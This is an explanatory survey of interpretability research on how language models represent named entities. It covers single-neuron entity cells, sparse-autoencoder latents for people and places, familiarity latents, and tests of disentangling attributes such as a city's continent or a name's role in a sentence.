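They chose 200 popular entities, partly from PopQA, a set of questions built from Wikidata. The list has 48 people, 82 places, 6 organisations and 64 other entries, most of them films and television series. They searched seven models and got the clearest results in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers with about 19,000 MLP neurons each.

For each entity, they gave the model short prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded the activation $a$ of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they standardised each activation with the neuron's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over 399 general prompts. They then computed a stability score $S$ over the entity's own prompts:

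$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}, \qquad S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{(\text{standard deviation of } z) + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is one millionth and only prevents division by zero. For example, a neuron with $z$ values of 10 and 12 on two prompts about Trump has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 121. A second neuron with values of 20 and 4 has a higher mean, 12, but a standard deviation of 8, so it scores only 18. The neuron with the highest score in the whole model becomes the entity's candidate cell.

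In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidate cells were in layers 0 to 5, although the search covered all 28 layers. The two exceptions were in layers 22 and 27, for the titles "Power" and "Saw", which are also ordinary words.

The score measures how consistently a neuron responds to one entity but doesn't compare entities, so a neuron that fires for every president could score highest for Trump. Yona and colleagues also used only two prompts per entity, which they acknowledge can make the choice of neuron unstable. A neuron can get a tiny standard deviation by chance. For example, one with $z$ values of 3.00 and 3.01 scores about 1,800, far more than the neuron with values of 10 and 12.

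The results suggest that neither weakness matters much in this model. The published map contains 197 different cells for the 200 entities, so the search did not keep selecting the same few general neurons. Repeating the search on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights differ slightly, gave exactly the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities. A top cell selected because of a chance tie between two prompts would rarely stay the same after that change.

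### Suppressing and injecting a cell

To test whether the model uses a cell, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by a factor lowered in steps from 1 to −3. They then measured how likely the model was to give correct facts about the entity, on a scale that uses unfamiliar names as a baseline. Obama's candidate cell is neuron 10,941 in layer 2. At a factor of −3, the model's score for facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.123, while the score for Trump, the control, was 0.996.

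Across the whole list, which did not include Marie Curie, 131 of the 200 cells passed an automated version of this test. The test required a substantial loss for the matching entity without a general breakdown of the model. Places passed more often (56 of 82) than people (26 of 48).

Because the factor is negative, the test shows that the 131 cells can block recall, but it doesn't show that recall would fail if they were inactive.

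The injection test works the other way round. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" At the placeholder, they set the neurons in the cell's layer to their average activations over many entities. Then they changed the one cell to

$$a = m + \alpha\,(v - m)$$

where $m$ is the cell's average activation over entities and $v$ is its activation when the real name is present. The question counted as answered if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

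Testing the 131 cells took 262 questions, two for each entity. The main comparison uses only the 109 questions that the model answered correctly with the real name in place. Injecting the matching cell recovered the answer in 63.3% of cases. The average activations alone recovered it in 1.8%, as did injecting another entity's cell. Adding more cells hardly helped. Of the 79 entities with at least one usable question, 41 passed with a single cell and 42 with up to five.

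The strength $\alpha$ makes these figures harder to interpret. At $\alpha = 1$, the cell has the activation it would have if the name were present, but Yona and colleagues tried nine strengths from 1 to 200 for each entity and reported the best. If $m$ is 0.5 and $v$ is 8, a strength of 16 sets the cell to 120.5, probably far outside its normal range. Choosing the best of nine attempts also raises the success rate, but it cannot explain most of the effect, because nine independent attempts with a 1.8% chance each would succeed at least once in about 15% of cases, far below 63.3%.

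A single neuron can therefore steer the model to a particular entity, though perhaps more weakly than normal. Under a stricter criterion, injecting the neuron had to restore at least 30% of the answer's normal probability and clearly outperform both controls. Seventy-four of the 131 neurons passed, so 37% of the original 200 entities have a single neuron that met both the suppression and injection criteria.

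### Spellings, and names that share a cell

Yona and colleagues repeated the search with altered names to test whether a neuron represents a person or responds only to a certain string of tokens. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" had the same top neuron. "FBI" and its full form shared a neuron, and so did "Paris" written in several scripts. Because these variants have few or no tokens in common, the results are good evidence that the neurons respond to something more general than spelling. However, the evidence for Qwen2.5-7B comes from one name for each kind of variation.

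Three pairs of entities share a cell, which is evidence against this: Japan and the Empire of Japan, Troy and Helen of Troy, and Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. The two names in each pair end in the same word, and the search examined only the last token. The Madrid cell passed the suppression test for both the city and the club. Someone who saw it fire could not tell whether the text was about the city or the club.

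The cells do not simply detect the last word, because Mexico and New Mexico have different cells. But some names do share a cell, so testing whether the Obama cell is specific to one person requires a control with the same surname. Michelle Obama would be a harder test than Trump, who has held the same office as Barack Obama but has a different surname.

The only entity on the list with a number for a name is "19", probably the album by Adele, which Qwen tokenizes as "1" and "9". Its top cell was in layer 0 and failed the suppression test. This result doesn't support the existence of number cells, though one title is little evidence about numbers.

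### Weaker results in other models

Yona and colleagues ran the same tests on models from other developers. The table shows how many of the 200 candidate cells passed the suppression test and how many of those also passed the injection test, with up to five cells injected at once.

| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
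| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo, the best of the other four models, suppressing a cell also impaired recall of facts about the control entity. Across these four models, altered spellings led to the same cell only 30 to 50% of the time, and the candidate cells were spread over more layers, including deeper ones. Results also varied within the Qwen family. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, 123 cells passed the suppression test, but in the newer Qwen3-8B the injection effects were weaker, and the test with Obama and Trump was too noisy to use as the main example.

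Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may explain the gap. The gap could also come from the method, which ranks single neurons and would miss an entity that the model represents with several. The results for Llama and Mistral are evidence against one neuron per name, but those models might still have one feature per name, since a feature can be a direction that doesn't line up with any single neuron.

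### From an early cell to the middle layers

The cells in Qwen2.5-7B also lie well before the middle layers, which are roughly layers 9 to 18 in a model of this depth. A cell in layer 2 writes a fixed vector into the residual stream, and later layers build on it. That vector might be a direction reserved for Obama, which could persist until the middle layers, or a sum of directions he shares with other people, such as one for politicians and one for Americans.

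The digit code for 67 shows why the tests cannot distinguish these cases. A single early neuron could detect "67" and write $\mathbf{t}_6 + \mathbf{u}_7$, the features for its two digits. Suppressing that neuron would harm recall of 67, and injecting it would restore recall. Yet every later layer would receive only the digit features, with no feature for the whole number. Yona and colleagues describe entity cells as access points to knowledge distributed elsewhere in the model. Researchers have to examine activations in the middle layers to find out whether a name has its own feature there.

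### Latents for people and places in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known middle-layer latents for names come from the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. They include latents for Richard Feynman, Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin, and for countries such as Canada and Iceland. Many also fire on descriptions of the person or country that don't contain the name.

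These latents might just reflect single neurons in earlier layers. Templeton and colleagues looked for such matches in a random sample of latents from their smallest SAE, comparing each latent's activity with that of every MLP neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. Most middle-layer latents in this model are therefore not copies of single neurons. But the sample wasn't limited to latents for famous names, so those could be among the other 18%.

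To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well a latent's description matched the text at about 1,000 of its activations. The scale ran from 0, where the description had nothing to do with the text, to 3, where it cleanly matched the words on which the latent fired. For a latent labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", strong activations almost always occurred on references to the bridge. Weaker activations also occurred on mentions of other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere.

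They published these ratings for four latents, chosen because their meanings seemed clear. Only one, the Golden Gate Bridge latent, was for a single named thing, and none was for a person. The evidence for the Feynman and Thatcher latents is mainly examples from the 20 passages on which each fired most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that such examples tend to make a latent look more specific than it is.

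The ratings also measure only precision. Recall is harder to measure because it requires a fair sample of all texts that mention the bridge. As a basic check, Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese. The Golden Gate Bridge latent had the highest average activation of all latents in each language. It also fired on images of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text.

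A clean latent for a name is usually one of several that fire on it. At the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five strongest latents were

- the one for the Golden Gate Bridge,
- one for the word "bridge" in several languages,
- one for phrases that contain "Golden Gate",
- one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and
- one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

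Only the first identifies the bridge by itself. The phrase latent comes close but would presumably also fire on Golden Gate Park.

The number of latents for one name also depends on the SAE. The smallest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. Each of the eleven may have high precision for San Francisco but probably has low recall. The model was the same in all three cases, so the count reflects the SAE more than how Claude represents the city.

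There is some evidence that Claude uses latents for names. Templeton and colleagues gave it the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and set each active latent to zero in turn. The Kobe Bryant latent was among the five whose removal most reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". It was also among the top two when they asked about his team's biggest rival. They describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and other prompts gave less clear results. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects, so strong activity was a poor guide to influence here.

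### How common a name must be to get a latent

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. To find out which concepts get a latent, they examined four categories, each with 100 to 200 members that had unambiguous one-word names: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAE's training data and checked the latents' labels as they had for Feynman.

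Frequent concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones usually did not. The point at which a concept had an even chance of its own latent depended on the number of live latents, meaning those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. If a concept makes up a share $f$ of the tokens and the SAE has $N$ live latents, the chance passes 50% when

$$f \times N \approx 1$$

The measured threshold was slightly below 1 in all three SAEs.

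Applying this to names requires the number of live latents. About 2% of the latents in the smallest SAE were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which leaves about 1.03 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million live latents. The table gives $f \times N$ for three invented names.

| How often the name occurs | Smallest SAE | Middle SAE | Largest SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 500,000 tokens | 2.1 | 5.5 | 23 |
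| Once in 5 million tokens | 0.21 | 0.55 | 2.3 |
| Once in 100 million tokens | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The most common name probably has a latent in every SAE, while the name that occurs once in 5 million tokens probably has one only in the largest. An SAE would need about 100 million live latents to have an even chance of including one for the rarest name. If 65% of its latents were dead, as in the largest SAE, it would need almost 290 million in total.

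A latent that works perfectly can also meet the definition of a dead latent if it responds only to a rare name. If the name occurred once in 100 million tokens, the latent would have a 90% chance of never activating in the 10-million-token sample.

Templeton and colleagues speculate that the threshold may be related to Zipf's law, which states that the frequency of the $n$th most common item is roughly proportional to $1/n$. If an SAE with $N$ live latents covers roughly the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest of them has a frequency proportional to $1/N$. They could not separate the effects of the SAE's training text from those of Claude's, because the two were very similar. A concept may lack a latent because the SAE rarely saw it or because Claude represents it less distinctly.

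None of the four categories contains people or numbers, and most personal names have more than one word, so the rule is only a rough guide for Marie Curie. The rule still limits what we can infer about the model from latents. Claude may have a feature for a borough even if the SAE has no latent for it, since a larger SAE might have found one. A latent for a common name also does not prove that Claude has a separate feature for that name, because an SAE can lower its loss by giving a frequent combination of features its own latent, just as it could learn a latent for 67 in a model that uses digits. We would expect latents to depend strongly on frequency in both cases.

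### The Rwanda latent

A country latent in the largest SAE is labelled "Rwanda", and its published examples all concern that country. A critic objected that, judging by the highlighting in these examples, the latent does not fire on the word "Rwanda" at all, and thought it implausible that the latent represents the country. The critic also found that the Lincoln latent fires very consistently on different forms of his name, while the Thatcher latent fires unevenly on the parts of her name.

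If this reading of the highlighting is correct, the latent may still be about Rwanda. In several examples, a description follows the name, such as "a Central African country that experienced social upheaval" or a mention of its border with Tanzania. The latent could fire on those later tokens, where Claude has already read the name and is processing facts about the country. Templeton and colleagues report that many country latents fire when a text describes the country, although these latents also fire on its name. Another latent might cover the name itself, which would be a case of feature splitting or absorption.

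The explanation of a single activation would then depend on which token the researcher chose. The latent labelled "Rwanda" would be inactive at the last token of "Rwanda" but active a few words later. Testing the latent on many sentences that name Rwanda, and on others that describe it without naming it, would show where it fires. Testing it on sentences about neighbouring Burundi would show whether it distinguishes the two countries.

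### Latents for familiar and unfamiliar names

A latent can fire on Marie Curie's name in almost any sentence without containing any information about who she is. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found latents that mark whether a model recognises a name. They studied Gemma 2 2B and 9B with the Gemma Scope SAEs, using a set of about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they left out the cases in between.

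For every latent, they measured the share of known and unknown entities on which it fired at the last token of the name. The difference between the two shares is the latent's separation score:

$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

A latent that fires on 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85. To find general latents, Ferrando and colleagues computed the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, then chose the latent whose lowest score across the four types was highest. They chose a latent for unknown entities in the same way. In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose through the early layers and levelled off around layer 9, about a third of the way through the model.

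The chosen latents respond to small changes in a name. The known-entity latent fires on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", while the unknown-entity latent fires on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". But the known-entity latent also fires on LeBron James and San Francisco. It was selected because it fires on as many known names as possible, so it is nearly useless for telling them apart. In an explanation of the last token of "Marie Curie", it would show that the model recognises the name, but it would look much the same for Einstein.

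These latents carry information about familiarity, but they miss many cases. Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation (at most 0.067) between the latents' activity and token probability on ordinary web text, which suggests that the latents don't simply reflect how much easier famous names are to complete. They also tested 283 songs released after the models had been trained. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity latent fired on 53% of the titles and the known-entity latent on 6%. In the 9B model, the figures were 55% and 22%.

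These directions also influence whether a model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity direction to the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused to answer almost every question, and the addition could make it refuse even questions about well-known players. Adding the known-entity direction made refusals of questions about unknown entities slightly less common, and in some cases the model invented an answer. The added vectors were large, about twice the length of the activation itself. Part of the effect comes through later attention heads that normally retrieve facts about the name. The unknown-entity direction reduced their attention to it.

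Ferrando and colleagues repeated the study on Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs from another team. The best latents were again in the middle layers. Adding the unknown-entity direction again increased refusals, but adding the known-entity direction did not reduce them. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) later used the same kind of latents in a method for making models forget. The method selects them by comparing known names such as "Harry Potter" with invented ones such as "Jaime Vasquez". It applies the earlier finding but does not independently test it.

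Familiarity is another possible explanation for the suppression results in Qwen2.5-7B. If multiplying the Obama cell by −3 makes his name look unfamiliar, the model may stop retrieving facts about him even though other units still identify him. Familiarity explains the injection results less well. A cell that only signalled familiarity should work for any entity, but injecting another entity's cell recovered the right answer in only 1.8% of cases, so the matching cell must add information about the entity's identity.

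## Names as bundles of attributes, and names met only in context

An entity cell can steer a model towards Barack Obama, but later layers need particular facts about him, such as his job or his birthplace. The middle layers might represent each fact with a feature that many people share. Obama would then be represented as a bundle of attributes, much as 36 is represented by its last digit and rough size. Other names come with no such facts, so in "John and Mary went to the store", the model has to keep track of John using only his name and his part in the sentence.

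### Changing one fact about Paris

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether researchers can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. Suppose Llama 2-7B is given "Paris is in the continent of". The researcher replaces part of the activation at "Paris" with the same part of the activation at "Tokyo" in "Tokyo is a large city". If this part encodes the continent, the model should output "Asia" instead of "Europe". If it encodes only the continent, the same replacement in "People in Paris speak" should leave the output as "French".

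The cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to Tokyo's value. The isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer remains correct for Paris. The disentangle score is their average:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

An intervention that did nothing would have an isolation score near 100% and a cause score near zero, for an average of about 50%. Only an average well above 50% is evidence that a method separated an attribute from the rest.

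The best method in the comparison, multi-task distributed alignment search (MDAS), learns a subspace for each attribute. If the rows of $\mathbf{W}$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the new activation is

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{Paris}} + \mathbf{W}^\top\mathbf{W}\,(\mathbf{x}_{\text{Tokyo}} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{Paris}})$$

Training adjusts $\mathbf{W}$ so that the swap changes the target attribute and nothing else. Huang and colleagues trained the SAE without this objective, on Wikipedia sentences that mention the entities. They then used a linear classifier to pick the latents that best predict an attribute, and set those latents to their values for Tokyo.

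The table shows results for cities and Nobel laureates that were not in the methods' training data. The activations come from layer 16 of 32 for cities and layer 7 for laureates.

| Attribute | SAE: cause | SAE: isolation | MDAS: cause | MDAS: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City: continent | 15.2% | 82.5% | 69.2% | 92.1% |
| City: country | 70.0% | 40.4% | 65.6% | 82.7% |
| City: language | 5.0% | 91.8% | 51.7% | 86.4% |
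| Laureate: field | 54.0% | 43.4% | 58.0% | 86.9% |
| Laureate: gender | 63.7% | 71.3% | 78.0% | 93.4% |
| Laureate: country of birth | 49.0% | 39.8% | 28.0% | 88.8% |
| Laureate: birth year | 0.7% | 80.1% | 2.0% | 85.2% |

Across all five kinds of entity, which also included verbs, physical objects and occupations, the SAE had an average disentangle score of 48.6%, and MDAS scored 60.1%. When the entities were familiar but the prompts were new, the scores were 46.8% and 65.6%. The SAE therefore did no better than an intervention that changes nothing. Its latents had almost no effect on language and a large effect on country, but when they changed country they usually changed other attributes as well.

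This is weak evidence against SAEs in general. The SAE had only 16,384 latents and was trained on 100,000 sentences for each kind of entity. The classifier chose latents based on what they predict rather than their effect on the answer. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction also loses information, which can lower both scores.

The MDAS results are more informative about the model. In most cases, MDAS could change the continent Llama 2 gave for an unseen city, so the model must represent continents in much the same way for many cities. However, a continent need not be a single direction, since the subspaces that got high scores had around 160 dimensions, about 4% of the activation's 4,096.

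Some attributes were hard to separate with any of the five supervised methods, especially a city's country and language, and its latitude and longitude. The model may infer the language from the country, in which case moving Paris to Japan should change the language too. Separation improved with depth. For the country, the isolation score rose from about 50% at layer 8 to 80% at layer 16, where the disentangle score was highest. Cities in this model therefore seem to become bundles of separable attributes by the middle layers.

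### A laureate's field and birth year

The results for laureates are relevant to Marie Curie, who won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on layer 7 and tested them on laureates left out of training. The probes gave the right gender for 93%, the right field for 82% and the right country of birth for 63%, but the right award year for only 8% and the right birth year for 1%. When the prompts were new but the laureates had been included in training, the probes got all five attributes right every time.

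Comparing new and familiar people helps separate shared features from individual ones. If every laureate had a direction unrelated to the others, a probe could learn the correct answer for each person in its training set but would have to guess for anyone else. Laureates must therefore partly share features for field and gender. Birth year may be available at this layer only through the person's identity, so a list of latents at "Marie Curie" might include "physicist" and "woman" but nothing about 1867.

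The test is less reliable for years than for the other attributes. The methods learned from about 300 laureates, while the full dataset contains 145 different birth years, so most years had few examples. A probe with a separate class for each year also cannot use a periodic number code. MDAS does not have this second problem, but it changed the birth year in only 2.0% of cases for unseen laureates and 12.3% for familiar ones. Llama 2 may look up the year after layer 7, which comes before the middle layers. Without the year, the shared attributes would often fail to identify a person, since many American men, for example, have won the physics prize.

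### The same test on other sparse autoencoders

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested SAEs under more favorable conditions. They used four published SAEs, 40 cities with single-token names, and only two attributes, country and continent. They also trained a mask to select which latents to swap. The mask gives each latent a value between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the latent's strength for Paris is replaced by its strength for Tokyo. Training pushes these values to 0 or 1 according to their effect on the answers. For comparison, they trained a mask on the individual dimensions of the residual stream and used distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that MDAS extends, to learn a subspace.

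The table shows the results at layer 5 of GPT-2 small's 12 layers when the aim was to change the country but keep the continent.

| Units swapped | Country changed | Continent kept | Disentangle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned subspace (DAS) | 98% | 91% | 94% |
| Single dimensions | 97% | 49% | 73% |
| OpenAI's top-k SAE | 88% | 53% | 70% |
| Bloom's SAE | 79% | 48% | 64% |
| Apollo's two SAEs | 66% | 22% | 44% |

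At layer 1, OpenAI's SAE scored 73%, slightly above the 71% for single dimensions, while DAS scored 94%.

The best SAE did no better than the single dimensions, which probably did not separate country from continent. To change the country at layer 5, the mask swapped 88% of the single dimensions, and the continent stayed correct in 49% of cases. To change the continent, it swapped only 12%, and the continent came out as intended in 46%. Both results would follow if nearly half of the pairs were cities on the same continent. Only those pairs would have the intended continent after a swap of almost all the dimensions in the first test or almost none in the second.

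The DAS score has its own weakness, because its training and test sets contained different pairs but drew on the same 40 cities. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, which is enough for a method to fit each city individually without finding a continent feature they share. The tests on unseen cities in Llama 2 are better evidence for shared features, even though the scores were lower.

Researchers have since run a similar test on a larger model. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of SAE tests, includes a version of RAVEL with a learned mask. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran it five times on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, near the middle of the model. The disentangle score averaged 70.6% and the cause score 67.6%, which implies an isolation score of 73.6%. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026)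 reports a disentangle score of 71.7% for an SAE that was also for layer 12, with 69.8% for cause and 73.6% for isolation.

Groups of latents in these newer SAEs can therefore change one attribute and mostly preserve the others. The improvement over the 48.6% in Llama 2 is hard to interpret, because the model, the SAEs and the method of choosing latents all changed. The mask can also select many latents, so a good score does not show that a single latent represents a city's country. Small differences between SAEs mean little on this test. When Chanin compared four similar designs, each trained from three random starting points, a different design had the highest cause score for each starting point.

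### From athletes' names to their sports

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. The prompts had the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the answer was always baseball, basketball or American football. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the sport, so the model has to combine them. Early attention layers bring the first name to the name's last token. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then gradually build an activation from which a linear projection can read the sport. A network made from only these five MLP layers still recalled the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes.

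Nanda and colleagues could not trace this lookup to particular neurons, or even to one layer. Cutting the connections between the five MLPs damaged recall, so the layers do not simply repeat the same computation. To have complete control over the data, they also trained small networks to memorise arbitrary labels for pairs of integers, but found these networks no easier to interpret. They concluded that they had mostly failed to explain the mechanism and recommended treating the early MLPs as a lookup table and studying the activations it produces.

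No rule connects an athlete's name to a sport, so a model has to memorise each case, and there may be little more to explain. The earlier of these layers may turn each name into an arbitrary code, and the later ones may look up the sport from that code. The intermediate steps would then have no meaning that a label could capture. Facts about different people are also easy to store in the same neurons, because a single token never has to represent both Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth.

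More recent work has built such storage directly. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, constructed MLPs that hold a chosen set of facts. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, then gave a simpler construction that needs no training and works inside a transformer. In its simplest form, a Hebbian memory stores pairs of a key $\mathbf{k}_i$, such as an athlete's name, and a value $\mathbf{v}_i$, such as a sport, in a single matrix. If the keys have length 1, then

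$$\mathbf{M} = \sum_i \mathbf{v}_i\,\mathbf{k}_i^\top, \qquad \mathbf{M}\,\mathbf{k}_j = \mathbf{v}_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (\mathbf{k}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

The second sum is interference from the other facts, and it is small if the keys are nearly perpendicular. Every fact can affect every entry of $\mathbf{M}$, so no part of the matrix is reserved for Michael Jordan. Garcia and colleagues report that their construction stores facts at the best rate information theory allows. An MLP can therefore store facts efficiently without reserving neurons for them, although this does not prove that trained models do so.

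The entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B need not contradict these results, because identifying one popular name is a different task from working out an attribute for 1,500 athletes. The results also come from different models. In Pythia, the lookup is spread over many neurons, but the sport it produces is easy to read with a linear projection. An SAE could therefore have a clean latent for "basketball player" even though no neuron in the earlier layers has that meaning.

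### One feature for Paris, a bundle, or both

A general way to write the activation at "Paris" is

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{Paris}} = \mathbf{f}_{\text{France}} + \mathbf{f}_{\text{French}} + \mathbf{f}_{\text{Europe}} + \dots + \mathbf{e}_{\text{Paris}}$$

Each $\mathbf{f}$ is an attribute that Paris shares with other cities, and $\mathbf{e}_{\text{Paris}}$ is a direction for Paris alone. If only $\mathbf{e}_{\text{Paris}}$ were present, later layers would have to look up every attribute from it. The MDAS results rule this out for layer 16 of Llama 2, because a subspace learned from other cities could not change the continent of Paris if Paris had only its own direction. If $\mathbf{e}_{\text{Paris}}$ were absent, the shared attributes would have to identify Paris by themselves. Country, language, continent and time zone are not enough, since Lyon has the same four, but finer attributes such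 as "capital city" might be.

One way to test for $\mathbf{e}_{\text{Paris}}$ is to replace Paris's values in all the known attribute subspaces with Tokyo's and then ask about another attribute, such as the river that runs through the city. If the model still answers "the Seine", the rest of the activation must contain more information about Paris. If it names a river in Tokyo, the activation may have contained nothing about Paris beyond the swapped attributes. But subspaces of 160 directions might also have included $\mathbf{e}_{\text{Paris}}$ by accident, so a second test should swap everything outside them instead. If the river then changes but the country remains France, the model has information that identifies the city separately from its country.

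If an SAE has a latent for Paris, the researcher can also remove that latent's direction from the activation at "Lyon", just as removing 67's direction from the activation for 61 reveals a digit code. The model should become worse at recalling Lyon's country, language and continent if the latent combines France, French and Europe, but not if it represents only Paris.

The evidence is consistent with both kinds of code, at different depths. In the early layers of Llama 2, the subspaces that MDAS learned did not work on unseen cities, as expected if the model had only combined the tokens of each name. By layer 16, the representations of cities contained shared attributes. A separate direction for Paris may persist alongside these attributes. The latents for famous people and places in Claude 3 Sonnet could be separate directions of this kind, but they could also represent common combinations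 of attributes.

### A name the model knows nothing about

A model can't look up facts about a person who exists only in the sentence it is reading. The standard test of how it handles such names is indirect object identification, which Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small in 2022. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". First, some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and pass on his name and his position in the sentence. Other heads use this information to reduce the attention that later heads, called "name movers", give to John. The name movers then copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

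Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, described each sentence by three attributes: the recipient's name, the giver's name and which of them comes first. They computed a vector for each value of each attribute. The vector for Mary as the recipient is the average activation over all sentences in which she is the recipient, minus the average over all sentences. An activation $\mathbf{a}$ in one of the attention heads is then approximately

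$$\mathbf{a} \approx \bar{\mathbf{a}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{recipient = Mary}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{giver = John}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{order = recipient first}}$$

To change the recipient from Mary to Mike, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) subtracted Mary's vector from the model's activation and added Mike's. In the first version of their paper, they compared such edits with inserting the activation from a sentence that named Mike. The two methods produced the same prediction in over 80% of cases at every location they tested. For the giver's name, this is weak evidence that the edits work, because the predictions often matched without any edit.

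In these heads, a name in a given role therefore acts much like a single direction, though that direction might be a sum of smaller parts. For example, the vectors for Mary and Anna could share a component for female names, and averaging over sentences would not reveal it.

### How many latents it takes to edit a name

SAEs don't provide a vector for Mary, so Makelov and colleagues used an algorithm to choose which latents to remove and which to add. It searched for the few changes that brought the activation closest to the target sentence's activation. The smallest useful edit removes one latent and adds another, like the supervised edit.

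In the 2024 version, SAEs trained on ordinary web text often needed 32 or more changes to have a clear effect, and these edits sometimes replaced nearly the whole activation. SAEs trained only on the test sentences did better, but not as well as the supervised vectors. The 2025 version added two newer designs, gated and top-k SAEs, also trained on the test sentences. Changing two latents in these SAEs worked about as well as the supervised edit, particularly in the top-k SAEs, which had three active latents per activation, one for each attribute. The method also worked on years, using an older type of SAE. In sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to the year 17", swapping two latents gave the same prediction as changing the starting year in 90% of cases, compared with 38% with no edit.

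Makelov and colleagues also searched for latents that each matched a single name, using activations from a name mover head in layer 10. With the best settings, they found a latent for 85% of recipients' names but only 10% of givers' names. They required an F1 of at least 0.5, a fairly low standard that a latent can meet with precision or recall as low as one third. With other SAE sizes and sparsity penalties, the share for recipients fell as low as zero for the same model.

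The difference probably arose because the recipients' vectors were slightly longer, an effect the researchers call feature occlusion. When they shortened those vectors, the SAEs learned more latents for givers. Both names affected the model's answer to a similar degree, so the lack of a latent for a giver's name did not show that the model didn't use it.

SAEs can also use too many latents for a simple attribute. The order of the two names has only two possible values, but SAEs with a sparsity penalty split it into ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small group of sentences with the same order, and the groups had no clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues call this over-splitting and report it for the order but not for the names. The splits were more alike across random starting points and training sets than expected by chance, so overfitting does not fully explain them. In a toy model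 with two round clouds of points, an SAE with many randomly placed latents had a lower loss than one with a single latent for each cloud.

The good results for two-latent edits may not carry over to ordinary SAEs. In the test sentences, almost nothing varies except the names and their order, so each name is common enough to warrant a latent. Makelov and colleagues also tried top-k SAEs trained on general text, in a small model trained on children's stories. The model had to recall an animal and a sport that a child in the story loved. Like the names in the test sentences, these had to come from the text. Even changing eight latents did not match the effect of the supervised edit.

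### Tying a name to its role

A code for names in a sentence also has to record who did what, which researchers call binding. If an activation only added up features for "Mary", "John", "giver" and "recipient", the sum would be the same whether John gave the book to Mary or Mary gave it to John, just as the digit code is the same for 67 and 41 as for 61 and 47.

The vectors in Makelov and colleagues' formula avoid this because a name has a different vector for each role:

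$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{recipient = Mary}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{giver = John}} \neq \mathbf{u}_{\text{recipient = John}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{giver = Mary}}$$

The model encodes the order of the names separately, and researchers can change this part of the code without changing who the two people are. Identity is more tied to role, since "Mary" has one vector as the recipient and another as the giver. If the two vectors pointed in similar directions, the model would have a general code for "Mary" with a smaller part for her role. If they were unrelated, a latent that detects one would not detect the other.

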